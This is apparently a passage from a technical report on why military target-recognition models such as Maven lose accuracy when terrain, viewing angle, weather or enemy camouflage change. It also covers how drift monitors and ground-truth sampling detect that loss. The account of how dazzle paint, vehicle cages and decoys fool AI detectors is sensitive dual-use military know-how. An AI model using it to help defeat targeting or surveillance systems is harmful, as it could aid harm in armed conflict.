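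The paper's results for the detectors don't support its conclusion that more varied training data made all the models more stable. YOLOv5 scored 0.54 in April after training on 100 frames from the coldest single day, and 0.49 after training on 100 frames from the whole of February. Spreading the same number of frames over a winter month did not make up for the lack of spring images.

Adding 100 frames from March raised YOLOv5's score to 0.66 in April and 0.61 in August. Some of this gain probably came from doubling the training data, because the January score also rose, from 0.79 to 0.87, even though January was already a good match for February.

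### Terrain and background

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from radio echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but its images depend heavily on what surrounds the target. Trees and buildings can block the echo from a vehicle or add echoes of their own.

The main test of radar recognition since the 1990s has been MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles released by the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In the "standard operating condition", models train on images taken looking 17° down from the horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15°, and networks now score about 99%. In the "extended operating conditions", researchers vary the angle, vehicle version, background or noise level, or hide part of the target.

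Much of that 99% accuracy may have little to do with the vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a 16-pixel-wide border of ground, and trained and tested a network on these borders. The network identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Shaya notes that radar researchers had warned since 2004 that the training and test images share the same ground clutter, so a network can learn to recognise the patch of ground where each vehicle stood.

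A newer dataset shows how much accuracy can fall when the terrain changes. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They trained ten networks on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images from a city, a factory and woodland. The best network identified 34% of the vehicles correctly. When training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the highest score was 96%.

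Shaya repeated the scene change with parts of each picture hidden:

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 97% | 23% |
| Background only | 76% | 7% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 95% | 31% |

Guessing would score 2.5%. The background was a useful clue in the training scenes but reduced the network's accuracy in new scenes, where the network scored 8 points higher without it.

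That is only a small part of the 74-point loss. Some of the rest may still come from the background, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle filled only about 45 of them. But the vehicle's own echoes also change when a wall shades it or a tree overlaps it, and hiding the rest of the picture can't restore them.

Nobody has published a test of this kind on Maven, though reliance on the background could explain part of its drop in the Philippines.

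Average scores can hide differences in model performance between landscapes, even when a dataset includes many of them. In *FairRSFM*, Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) sorted satellite images into six broad ecological groups and tested three large pretrained models on each. The overall scores consistently hid gaps between the groups.

### Sensor and viewing angle

A detector sees a flat picture of a solid object, and moving the sensor changes the picture. A tank from the side shows its wheels and tracks, and from overhead it shows its turret and engine deck. Radar images change even more. Radar sorts echoes by distance, and the top of an object is closer to a sensor in the sky than its base is, so the top appears shifted towards the sensor. Engineers call this layover. For an object of height h on flat ground and a depression angle d, the angle at which the sensor looks down,

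Shadow length = h / tan(d)

Layover shift = h × tan(d)

At a radar depression angle of 15°, a vehicle 3 metres high casts a radar shadow 11 metres long, and its top shifts by less than a metre in the image. At 60° the shadow is under 2 metres long and the shift is over 5 metres. A network that learned to recognise long shadows at 15° has little shadow to use at 60°.

Liu and colleagues tested each kind of change separately:

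| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best of ten networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Random 70% of all images | The other 30% | 96% |
| Radar frequency | X band | Ku band | 89% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves | One setting | Three other settings | 85% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 34% |
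| Direction the vehicle faces | 0–60° | 60–360° | 29% |

The 96% is somewhat inflated, because a random split can put nearly identical pictures of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets. Even so, switching the radar to another frequency reduced accuracy far less than viewing the same vehicles from a new direction. That may not hold for every new sensor, because both bands had the same fine resolution here and the team didn't test coarser images, such as those from a satellite.

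Shaya then tested how large a change in angle has to be to affect accuracy. Networks tested at the single angle they had trained on scored 83% to 89%. With 230 training images for each vehicle type, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Splitting the 230 images among two or three angles didn't help, because it left fewer images at the most useful angle. Splitting a larger collection might help.

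In both studies, a network had to identify a vehicle's exact type from 40 possibilities. Mistaking one saloon car for another counted as an error, so a force that only needed to know whether a vehicle was present would probably lose less accuracy. Still, the results make viewing angle a plausible main cause of the Air Force's 25% accuracy in 2021, when the second sensor was almost directly overhead.

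### Vehicles that change

Even an unmodified tank looks different when its turret turns. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey, lists such movement among the variations a recognition system must handle. The war in Ukraine has added much larger changes in appearance.

Russian and Ukrainian forces have both fitted vehicles with metal cages, nets and spikes, and Russian crews have armoured trucks with logs. The most extreme case is the Russian "turtle tank", whose hull and turret are covered by an iron shell that looks like a shed from some angles. The Telegraph's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks* describes designs changing so quickly that the next version might be appearing by the time Ukraine had taken apart a captured one. A detector that relied mainly on the outline of a turret and gun can no longer use it, even though the correct label is still "tank".

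In mid-2026 Russian trucks began to appear in bold black-and-white patterns. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training images. He said a person can still easily recognise the trucks, but a model would need thousands of new images, after which the pattern could change again. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

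Newdick (2026) acknowledges in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the paint's effectiveness is unknown. He adds that infrared sensors may be less affected, and that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint could then raise recall, the share of trucks the model detects.

Developers could try to build models that tolerate more variation. A model with a broader definition of a military truck copes better with new paint, but it is also likely to misidentify more civilian trucks as military. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military.

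Decoys cause concept drift because the images look the same as before but no longer reliably show real targets. Decoys range from canvas on wooden frames to inflatables that imitate a tank's heat and radar signature, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). In Forces News' *The art of deception*, the designer Victor Talanov identifies a Ukrainian rocket launcher in a Russian strike video as one of his inflatables. The Forces News report doesn't establish whether a person or software chose that target.

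None of these accounts gives a detector's score before and after the change. The nearest measurement is from a radar experiment by Shaya on incomplete training data. A network trained on images of 40 vehicle types at a depression angle of 15°, but of only 30 of those types at 60°. At 60°, it correctly identified the ten missing types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. It assigned about 90% of the missing types' images to one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate 60° images only with those types.

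If changes in equipment work the same way, a partial update could cause new errors. A developer who adds hundreds of pictures of caged T-90s, but none of caged T-72s, might teach the model that a cage means a T-90. Tests on the T-90 would still look good, just as the network in Shaya's experiment scored 69% on the 30 types it had seen at 60°.

### Rarer targets

Precision also falls when targets become rarer, as in the earlier example of the withdrawn launchers. If π is the share of image patches that contain a target, R is recall and F is the share of empty patches that set off a false alarm, then

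Precision = R × π / (R × π + F × (1 − π))

Suppose a hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate searches 10,000 patches. If 5% of them hold a target, it finds 400 of the 500 targets and raises 95 false alarms, for a precision of 81%. If only 0.5% hold a target, it finds 40 of 50 and raises about 100 false alarms, and precision falls to 29%. To restore 81%, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about a tenth without losing any recall.

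This can happen even if the enemy doesn't withdraw. Analysts who point a drone at a suspected base are searching ground where targets are common. If the same detector scans a whole province, most of what it processes is empty countryside. Maven may have produced many false alarms per square kilometre partly because it searched so much ground with so few targets.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, gives the formal definition of label shift, which assumes that each class looks the same as before. That assumption often fails in war, because the vehicles left in an area under attack are likely to be the best hidden. If recall in the example also fell to 40%, precision would drop to 17%.

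### Why confidence stays high

One might expect a struggling model to report low confidence, which would let operators filter out its mistakes. Often it doesn't, and part of the reason is arithmetic. A classifier gives each class on its list a raw score z, and many classifiers then turn these scores into confidence with a formula called softmax:

Confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over every class on the list. Only the differences between scores affect the result. Suppose a clear picture gives "truck" a score of 4 and "bus" a score of 1. With just those two classes, confidence in "truck" is 95%. If snow weakens the evidence for both, so that the scores are 1 and −2, confidence is still 95%. The formula compares the listed classes with one another and doesn't measure how far the picture is from the training data.

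Lehmann and colleagues found that the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was about 4 percentage points on clear images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, the gap was 32 to 82 points, depending on the network. Almost every network was overconfident, and became more so as the images got worse.

The usual remedies of rescaling the confidence scores with a separate set of clear images and averaging five classifiers did little. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Letting the networks decline to answer when their confidence was low didn't help much either, because many wrong answers came with high confidence. A unit's confidence threshold could likewise remove a smaller share of errors just when errors become more common.

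These networks classified whole scenes, whereas a detector may score a snow-covered car too low to display it, so the analyst sees no confidence score at all. Overconfidence is mainly a danger with false alarms and wrong labels. Shaya also describes the radar network's mistakes on missing vehicle types as confident, but reports only which type the network chose, not its scores.

### Large pretrained models

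Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a big image collection to recognize general visual patterns, and adapt it to a task with a smaller set of labels. In principle, a model trained on imagery from many places and seasons should lose less accuracy in a new place or season. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give limited support for this.

The best case for pretraining comes from radar. SARATR-X is a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, and Liu and colleagues tested it alongside HiViT, a network of the same design without the radar pretraining. SARATR-X was more accurate under every kind of change. But it also started from a higher score in matched conditions, 96% against 87%, so the points each network lost are a better test of robustness:

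| What changed | Points lost by HiViT | Points lost by SARATR-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar frequency | 16 | 7 |
| Polarisation | 20 | 12 |
| Depression angle | 55 | 57 |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 64 | 70 |
| Scene | 71 | 77 |

Pretraining roughly halved the loss from a new frequency and did nothing to narrow the much larger losses from new angles and scenes.

Shaya's tests suggest that SARATR-X loses accuracy in new scenes partly because it relies on the background. With the vehicle blanked out of MSTAR images, it still identified the vehicle 79% of the time, 6 points more than ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Radar pretraining may have taught SARATR-X to recognize terrain texture especially well, which helps only when the terrain is familiar. In new scenes it scored 17%, against 23% for ConvNeXt. The ranking is uncertain because Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X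 slightly ahead, but it scored below 20% in both studies.

Lehmann and colleagues tested optical imagery on eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven pretrained on everyday photographs. The two groups had almost equal accuracy on clear images, at 85% and 84%, and the satellite group was no more stable when the images got worse. It was also more overconfident. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour images, the gap between confidence and accuracy under medium cloud was 44 percentage points for the satellite group and 25 for the other. The satellite models' internal features changed less under cloud but lost just as much useful information, which may be why their confidence stayed high. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they have only correlations.

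Two other test suites, *REOBench* and *RSPDBench*, support this. *REOBench* (2025) tested foundation models for satellite and aerial imagery on six tasks with twelve kinds of image damage and found noticeable drops in performance, with large differences between models. In *RSPDBench* (2026), the models that coped best with blur and noise tended to do worst when the brightness was off. A buyer therefore can't pick one "robust" model from a general ranking. Clear-weather scores are also little help, because in the Lehmann study the networks' ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate sensor noise.

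Most of this damage is simulated. Lehmann and colleagues also trained only a thin final layer on top of each network, so fuller training might have done better. But when Shaya retrained all of SARATR-X, it still got only 17% in new scenes. A military model pretrained on classified imagery from many theatres might do better than any of these, but its developers would have to show that by testing it in places and at angles missing from the training data.

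## How drift is detected in the data

A model's confidence scores can stay high as its accuracy falls, so a unit needs some other warning that conditions have changed. One option is a drift monitor, a separate program that compares new imagery with stored imagery and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. A monitor needs no labels and can run on the day the images arrive. But it only measures change in the images, so it can't tell a commander whether the model is missing more launchers. To find out, engineers have to make assumptions about the change or check some of the model's results against ground truth.

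### How a monitor works

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office, funded DataEval (2026), an open-source library for checking computer-vision data. Its tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* goes through most of the steps for detecting drift, using ordinary photographs of things like cars, dogs and aeroplanes.

An engineer first chooses reference data. The tutorial uses 5,717 training photographs. For a fielded model, this choice determines what an alarm means. If the reference is the training set, scenes missing from it can trigger an alarm on the first day, which helps to find coverage gaps. If the reference is imagery from the weeks after fielding, when someone had checked that the model worked, an alarm means that something has changed since then. If the reference covers a whole year, the monitor may report a difference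 for a January batch because it contains only winter scenes, even if the training data had plenty of snow. Comparing January with the winter part of the reference avoids this.

The engineer then collects a window of new images. A short window gives an earlier warning, but a long one can reveal smaller changes. Video complicates the choice because frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one flight may hold little more information than a few dozen separate pictures. Most drift tests assume independent images, so they can flag the peculiarities of one flight as a lasting change. Taking a few frames from each of many flights helps avoid this error.

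Software reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features. In the tutorial, a pretrained network turns each photograph into 512 of them. The features describe the whole picture, so if a launcher covers 1% of a drone frame, they mostly reflect the other 99%. A drift monitor that uses them will detect snow more readily than a new kind of launcher. In 2026 DataEval added a way to cut out each detected object and compute features for it alone, but this can't help with objects the model missed, because they have no box to cut out.

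The tutorial's four tests found no drift between the training photographs and 5,823 others from the same collection. When the engineers added random noise to the second set, all four tests detected drift. The engineers then left the first 40% of the second set without noise and split the whole set into five windows of about 1,150 images. Every test flagged only the last three windows, which held the noisy images.

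That result depended on the alarm threshold. One of the tests trains a classifier to tell new images from old ones and scores it from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfect separation. The tutorial set the alarm at 0.55 for the full sets and 0.65 for the smaller windows. The first clean window scored 0.62, so the 0.55 threshold would have produced a false alarm. A unit should therefore set its threshold using data from a period when the model was known to be working, divided into windows of the size it will use.

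The DataEval library's guide *Acting on Results* treats a drift alarm as a reason to investigate and not, by itself, a reason to retrain. The library can compare the flagged images with records of when and how the force collected them. In the guide's example, time of day has the strongest association with being flagged, at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the sensor at 0.61 and altitude at 0.02. An investigator would start with time of day and the sensor, but couldn't separate their effects from these scores alone, because night flights may use a different camera.

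### Comparing two sets of images

The simplest tests take one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses F(z), the share of images whose value for that feature is z or less, and finds the largest gap between the two sets:

KS = max over z of |F_new(z) − F_ref(z)|

If 30% of the reference images and 75% of the new ones fall below some brightness, the statistic is at least 0.45. Software converts it to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. With 512 unchanged features and a 5% threshold, about 26 would look changed by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of features, so an alarm requires at least one feature with a p-value below 0.05/512, or about 0.0001.

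Per-feature tests can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose that bright scenes used to be sharp and dark ones blurred, and now it is the other way round. The overall shares of bright, dark, sharp and blurred images could all be the same as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. For m reference images x and n new images x′,

MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − [2 / (mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x′_j)

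where k measures how similar two images' features are:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

k is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls as the features differ more. The formula therefore adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. In an invented example, if all three averages are 0.60, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If only the average between the sets drops, to 0.45, the result is 0.30.

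The software estimates how large an MMD² chance alone could produce by pooling all the images, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating, perhaps 100 times. It raises an alarm if the original MMD² exceeds about 95% of the values from these random splits. In the tutorial, added noise produced an MMD² of 0.104, against a threshold of 0.00004. The calculation compares every pair of images, so doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the computation.

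Engineers can also run these tests on the model's outputs, such as its confidence in each class. This costs little, because the model has already computed them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the approaches on handwritten digits and tiny photographs that they had altered with noise, rotation and other changes. Testing each of a classifier's outputs separately worked best overall. Its detection rate depended heavily on the size of the change and the number of new images:

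| Size of change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The test usually detected a large change within 100 images, but it missed small changes almost half the time even with 10,000. When the researchers removed some or all of the images of one class, the test detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. An enemy that withdraws its launchers causes a similar change, which is probably harder to detect because launchers are much rarer in military imagery than any digit was in this experiment.

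### Monitoring a continuous stream

Rabanser and colleagues tested each batch once, but a fielded monitor may run every day for years. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model. If a unit ran an independent test at the 5% significance level every day, it would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in 30 days. People who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore the next alarm.

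Newer methods limit the chance of a false alarm over a monitor's whole life. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use a form of imaginary gambling. The software starts with a wealth of 1. It gives each new image a score, such as how uncertain the model is about it, and calculates p, the share of reference images with the same score or less. If nothing has changed, p averages about ½. Before seeing each image, the software bets that p will be above or below ½, and then multiplies its wealth by

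1 + κ × [η × (p − ½) − |η| × ε]

Here η is the size and direction of the bet and κ is a scaling constant. The charge ε allows for the reference data being only a sample. While nothing changes, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm to about 5%, plus a small allowance for an unrepresentative reference set. After a change, p tends to fall on one side of ½, so the bets start to win and wealth grows.

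The size of the reference set limits how small a change this monitor can detect. At 95% confidence, a standard formula gives an ε of about 0.14 for 100 reference images and 0.04 for 1,000. The monitor cannot reliably detect a change that moves the average of p by less than ε, however long it runs.

The researchers tested the monitor on 8,000 clean photographs followed by heavily damaged ones. With 1,000 reference images, it raised the alarm after a median of 51 damaged photographs, while an earlier method needed 245. Both methods keep the reference data fixed. If a monitor keeps adding new images to its reference data, as some older ones do, drifted images gradually enter that data and make later drifted images look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also describes this weakness.

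These guarantees assume independent scores, but scores from consecutive video frames aren't independent. The theory on detection delay also assumes an abrupt and lasting change, although the experiments included gradual drift in artificial data. If snow hides vehicles without changing the chosen score, the monitor won't detect the problem.

### The Defense Department's open test tools

DataEval is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that supplies common testing software to the US military. In CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the office gives JATIC's initial focus as image classification and object detection, which are also the main tasks of Maven's vision models. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes these functions:

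| Function | What it computes | A weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DriftUnivariate | The difference in each feature, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov or one of four other tests | Misses changes in how features combine |
| DriftMMD | Maximum mean discrepancy over all features | Slow on large sets |
| DriftDomainClassifier | How well a classifier can tell new images from reference images | Trains several classifiers for every check |
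| DriftKNeighbors | The distance from each new image to the most similar reference images | Depends on well-chosen features |
| DriftReconstruction | How badly a network trained to compress and rebuild reference images rebuilds new ones | Needs another trained network |
| DriftUncertainty | The change in how uncertain the model's class probabilities are | Misses confident errors |
| LabelParity | The change in how common each class is | Needs a label for each image or object |

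Of DriftUnivariate's other tests, the documentation recommends the Cramér–von Mises test for slow changes such as an ageing sensor. This test adds up the differences between the new and reference data over the whole range of values. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to extreme values, so it suits rare weather or unusual lighting. The library can also score how much a single image differs from the reference data. A batch can pass a drift test and still contain a few very unusual images that an analyst may want to see.

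DataEval doesn't cover robustness testing, but another JATIC tool, Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit, simulates realistic sensor and image conditions so developers can test a model before it encounters them. MORSE Corp's RealLabel, also a JATIC tool, uses model outputs to find likely labelling errors.

A library is also only part of a monitoring system. Someone has to connect it to the imagery, choose the features and thresholds, and decide who receives an alarm. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) predicted that drift would reduce performance and that adversaries would adapt, and it listed as an open question how to equip fielded systems for continuous monitoring. Public accounts of Maven don't describe its drift monitors, so it's unclear whether Maven uses any of these tools.

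### Why an alarm doesn't measure harm

A harmless change can set off any of these tests. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects taken from all sides, with one half-turn as the reference and the other as the new data. This set off a clear alarm, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. They also got an alarm when comparing the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the 6s leaned slightly differently, which was also harmless.

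Large windows cause more alarms about harmless changes, because with enough images even a trivial difference is statistically significant. DataEval's reconstruction test therefore counts at most 75 images when it calculates significance, however many it receives, so the average error has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 images and no cap, a rise of less than 0.02 standard deviations would be enough.

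Drift tests can also miss harmful changes. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 frames show a launcher, and new netting cuts the model's recall on launchers from 80% to 20%. A test on whole frames will very probably miss the change, because the other 995 frames look the same as before. Good decoys are even harder to detect.

An enemy may also look for changes that a monitor can't detect, since many different images reduce to the same features. Rabanser and colleagues note that their approach does not defend against a worst-case attack.

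Tests on the model's outputs are more relevant because a change in lighting that doesn't affect the outputs won't trigger them. But these tests don't detect the problem when the model is wrong with high confidence, as the networks in the Lehmann study often were under simulated cloud.

To test whether drift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell new images from old ones, having a person label the images it is most confident are new, and checking the fielded model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful changes from harmless ones with labels for only one in every 100 to 1,000 images. But the labelled images are the most unusual ones, so the model may do worse on them than on the new imagery as a whole, and they may include none of the rare targets a unit cares about.

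### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods also estimate the model's accuracy in new conditions, for example by reweighting old test results to match the new mix of images. In the earlier snow example, if a monitor found that 70% of the new images were snowy, the estimated accuracy would be 45%. This is correct only if the detector still scores 80% in clear weather and 30% in snow. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general assumption that P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, has not changed. If the enemy fills clearings with decoys, the old scores no longer apply, and the estimate won't reflect the change. The method also fails if the old test data lacks a condition such as snow, because there is no score for that condition to reweight.

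Other methods use the model's confidence. The simplest treats average confidence as an estimate of accuracy, so an average of 0.90 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. A more careful version uses labelled test images to set a confidence threshold. If the model is wrong on 20% of those images, engineers choose the threshold that 20% of them fall below, say 0.70. If 35% of the new images then fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 35%. Both versions fail when the model becomes overconfident.

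Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested both on radar detectors in changing seas. They trained each detector in one sea state, estimated its error rate in others, and compared the estimate with the actual rate, which gave 560 results. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, weighted so that cases with high and low error rates count equally.

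| Method | Target or no target | Five classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 32 | 38 |
| Share of images below a confidence threshold | 27 | 31–32 |
| Comparison with the class mix in training | 4 | 10 |
| The same comparison with a threshold | 2 | 6 |

The confidence methods mostly overestimated the detector's performance, and their errors were largest when the detector performed worst, which is when a unit most needs a warning.

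The two methods in the lower rows are the researchers' own, and they measure how far the detector's outputs have moved from the mix of classes in the training data. They did very well in this experiment, but they count a change in the mix as error even if the world has changed and the detector is right. The formula would give an estimated error rate of 45% to a perfect detector trained on data in which half the examples held a target and then used where only 5% do. The number of targets changes constantly in war, so the gaps may not be as small there as in this experiment. The methods can also miss errors that cancel out, such as when equal numbers of T-72s are labelled as T-90s and T-90s as T-72s.

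A second model can help estimate a fielded model's performance. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines a model's outputs with those of a large pretrained model and measures how well the first model agrees with the combined result. This helps if the two models make different mistakes. If both mistake a decoy for a launcher, their agreement makes the performance estimate too high.

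The methods so far mostly estimate the share of correct labels, which doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) estimate a detector's recall, precision and false alarms at every confidence threshold from a single unlabelled image. They took a small YOLO detector that finds people, degraded its test photographs with 17 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, and measured its performance under each one. They then trained a second network to predict those results from the detector's internal features. Its predicted precision–recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a baseline that assumed average performance everywhere.

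The predictions were good enough to choose a better threshold for each image, which raised overall recall from 51% to 57% but lowered precision from 89% to 80%. They were less reliable for limiting false alarms. Without a further correction based on labelled images, false alarms exceeded the limit in about 10 of 18 conditions.

The second network can recognise only conditions like those its developers simulated. Becker and colleagues report that outside this range, its predictions can be less accurate than assuming average performance. For a launcher under netting in good light, it would probably predict normal recall. It could be useful for fog or a dirty lens, where engineers know roughly what to simulate.

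### Checking a sample against ground truth

Measuring accuracy without such assumptions takes ground truth. To check precision, a unit picks detections at random and finds out independently what was there. Suppose that precision was 80% in testing and the unit wants to know if it has fallen to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula for the number of confirmed detections is

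n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old precision, p₁ is the lower one, and the constants come from the 5% and the 80%. This gives

n = [1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458]² / 0.10² ≈ 109

The unit would need only 29 confirmed detections to notice a fall from 80% to 60%, but about 420 to notice a fall to 75%. The formula treats the original 80% as exact. If that figure also came from a sample, the unit would need about 230 detections in each sample to notice a fall to 70%.

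Those 109 detections are enough for one overall precision figure. A unit that wants to track precision separately for each combination of four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather needs about 1,300 confirmed detections across the 12 conditions. The detections also have to be independent, so one launcher that appears in 50 frames counts as roughly one detection.

Recall takes more work to measure because someone has to search imagery in which the model reported nothing. If 0.5% of those frames contain a missed target, finding 20 misses means reviewing about 4,000 frames. At ten seconds a frame, that takes about 11 hours for one condition.

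Twenty misses still give only a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the model found 500 real targets and left 100,000 frames unflagged, with at most one target in each. Twenty misses in a sample of 4,000 unflagged frames suggest 500 misses in all, for a recall of 50%. But a sample with 20 misses is consistent with a true average of about 12 to 31, so recall could be anywhere from 39% to 62%.

A unit would find misses faster by searching more of the frames that scored just below the model's reporting threshold, though it would need to weight the results to correct for the uneven search. It still has to search some frames at random, because the model may have given a well-hidden launcher a score near zero. A force can also park its own vehicles in known places and count how many the model finds. This gives cheap and certain ground truth, but only for vehicles and camouflage that the force has.

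Estimates can make a small number of confirmed cases go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the unconfirmed cases and then correct its bias with the confirmed ones. In an invented example, the second model's labels imply that a detector is wrong on 15% of 10,000 unconfirmed detections. On 100 confirmed detections, its labels imply an error rate of 14%, but the true rate is 26%. The corrected estimate is

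15% + (26% − 14%) = 27%

The correction is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better model makes the estimate more precise. The correction requires the confirmed cases to be a random sample of the same stream.

The alarm in this method can come late because it depends on the average error since monitoring began. If a model had a 20% error rate for 90 days and then 40%, and the unit tolerated a rise of five points, the average would take 30 days after the change to reach the 25% limit, even if the unit knew every day's error rate exactly. Restarting the average from time to time would shorten the delay.

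### Why ground truth is scarce in operations

Few military units can get a random sample of confirmed detections. Zang and colleagues point out that noncooperative targets are hard to verify in real time, and that labelling radar data usually takes manual checks, several sources or later analysis. A vehicle may move before another sensor arrives, and a strike may leave wreckage too burnt to identify. Analysts' decisions to accept or reject detections are the most plentiful labels, but a good decoy can fool an analyst who sees only the picture the model saw.

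Units also tend to confirm the detections that matter most to them. Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections and a unit follows up only the 200 with the highest confidence. If 90% of those and 60% of the rest are real, overall precision is 66%, but the unit's records show 90%. More follow-up of the same kind wouldn't correct the figure. The unit would have to use some drone flights to check randomly chosen detections, including ones that nobody plans to strike, and a commander short of drones has good reasons to refuse.

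Secrecy rules separate the evidence further. The imagery may be on one network and the intercepted message that identifies the vehicle on a more restricted one, so the people who maintain the model may never learn that it was wrong. A developer without clearance to see the imagery may receive an alarm but not the images that would explain it.

Limited bandwidth is less of a problem for drift tests than for labeling. A list of 512 features per frame takes up about two kilobytes, so a drone with enough computing power could send features for thousands of frames over a poor link. But a person can't confirm from those features that a frame shows a launcher. The full-resolution frames needed for that may have to wait until the drone lands, and they may never arrive if it is lost.

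These delays can outlast the conditions a unit is trying to measure. At five independent confirmations a week, collecting 109 would take 22 weeks, so a sample begun in January snow would end in June.

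## What analysts and operators notice and miss

While a unit waits for ground truth, the people using a model are often the first to notice that it's performing badly. Maven's first users saw problems within days in 2017, and soldiers later noticed a decline when the weather changed. But people can judge only the images they look at, and the model's detections increasingly determine which ones they see.

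### Maven's first deployment

In early December 2017, about eight months after Project Maven began, the team ran its algorithms on video from ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Analysts supporting US Special Operations Command saw labelled boxes around people, vehicles and buildings, and the software tracked objects as they moved. A second program, Minotaur, calculated the objects' coordinates and placed them on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand.

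The developers trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the trial location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial and about 80% after just over a week, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Analysts corrected the labels it got wrong, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

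A 20-point gain in about a week is impressive if both figures came from comparable footage, but the article doesn't say whether they did. If the team measured the 80% at the same few sites that supplied the new training images, accuracy could have dropped again at the next site.

Accounts differ on where this happened. Government Executive places the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. According to the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, told a conference in May 2018 that the first algorithm had gone to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, names Somalia, which is in Africa Command's area. An African site would also fit better with Shanahan's remark that the place looked different from the Middle Eastern training video.

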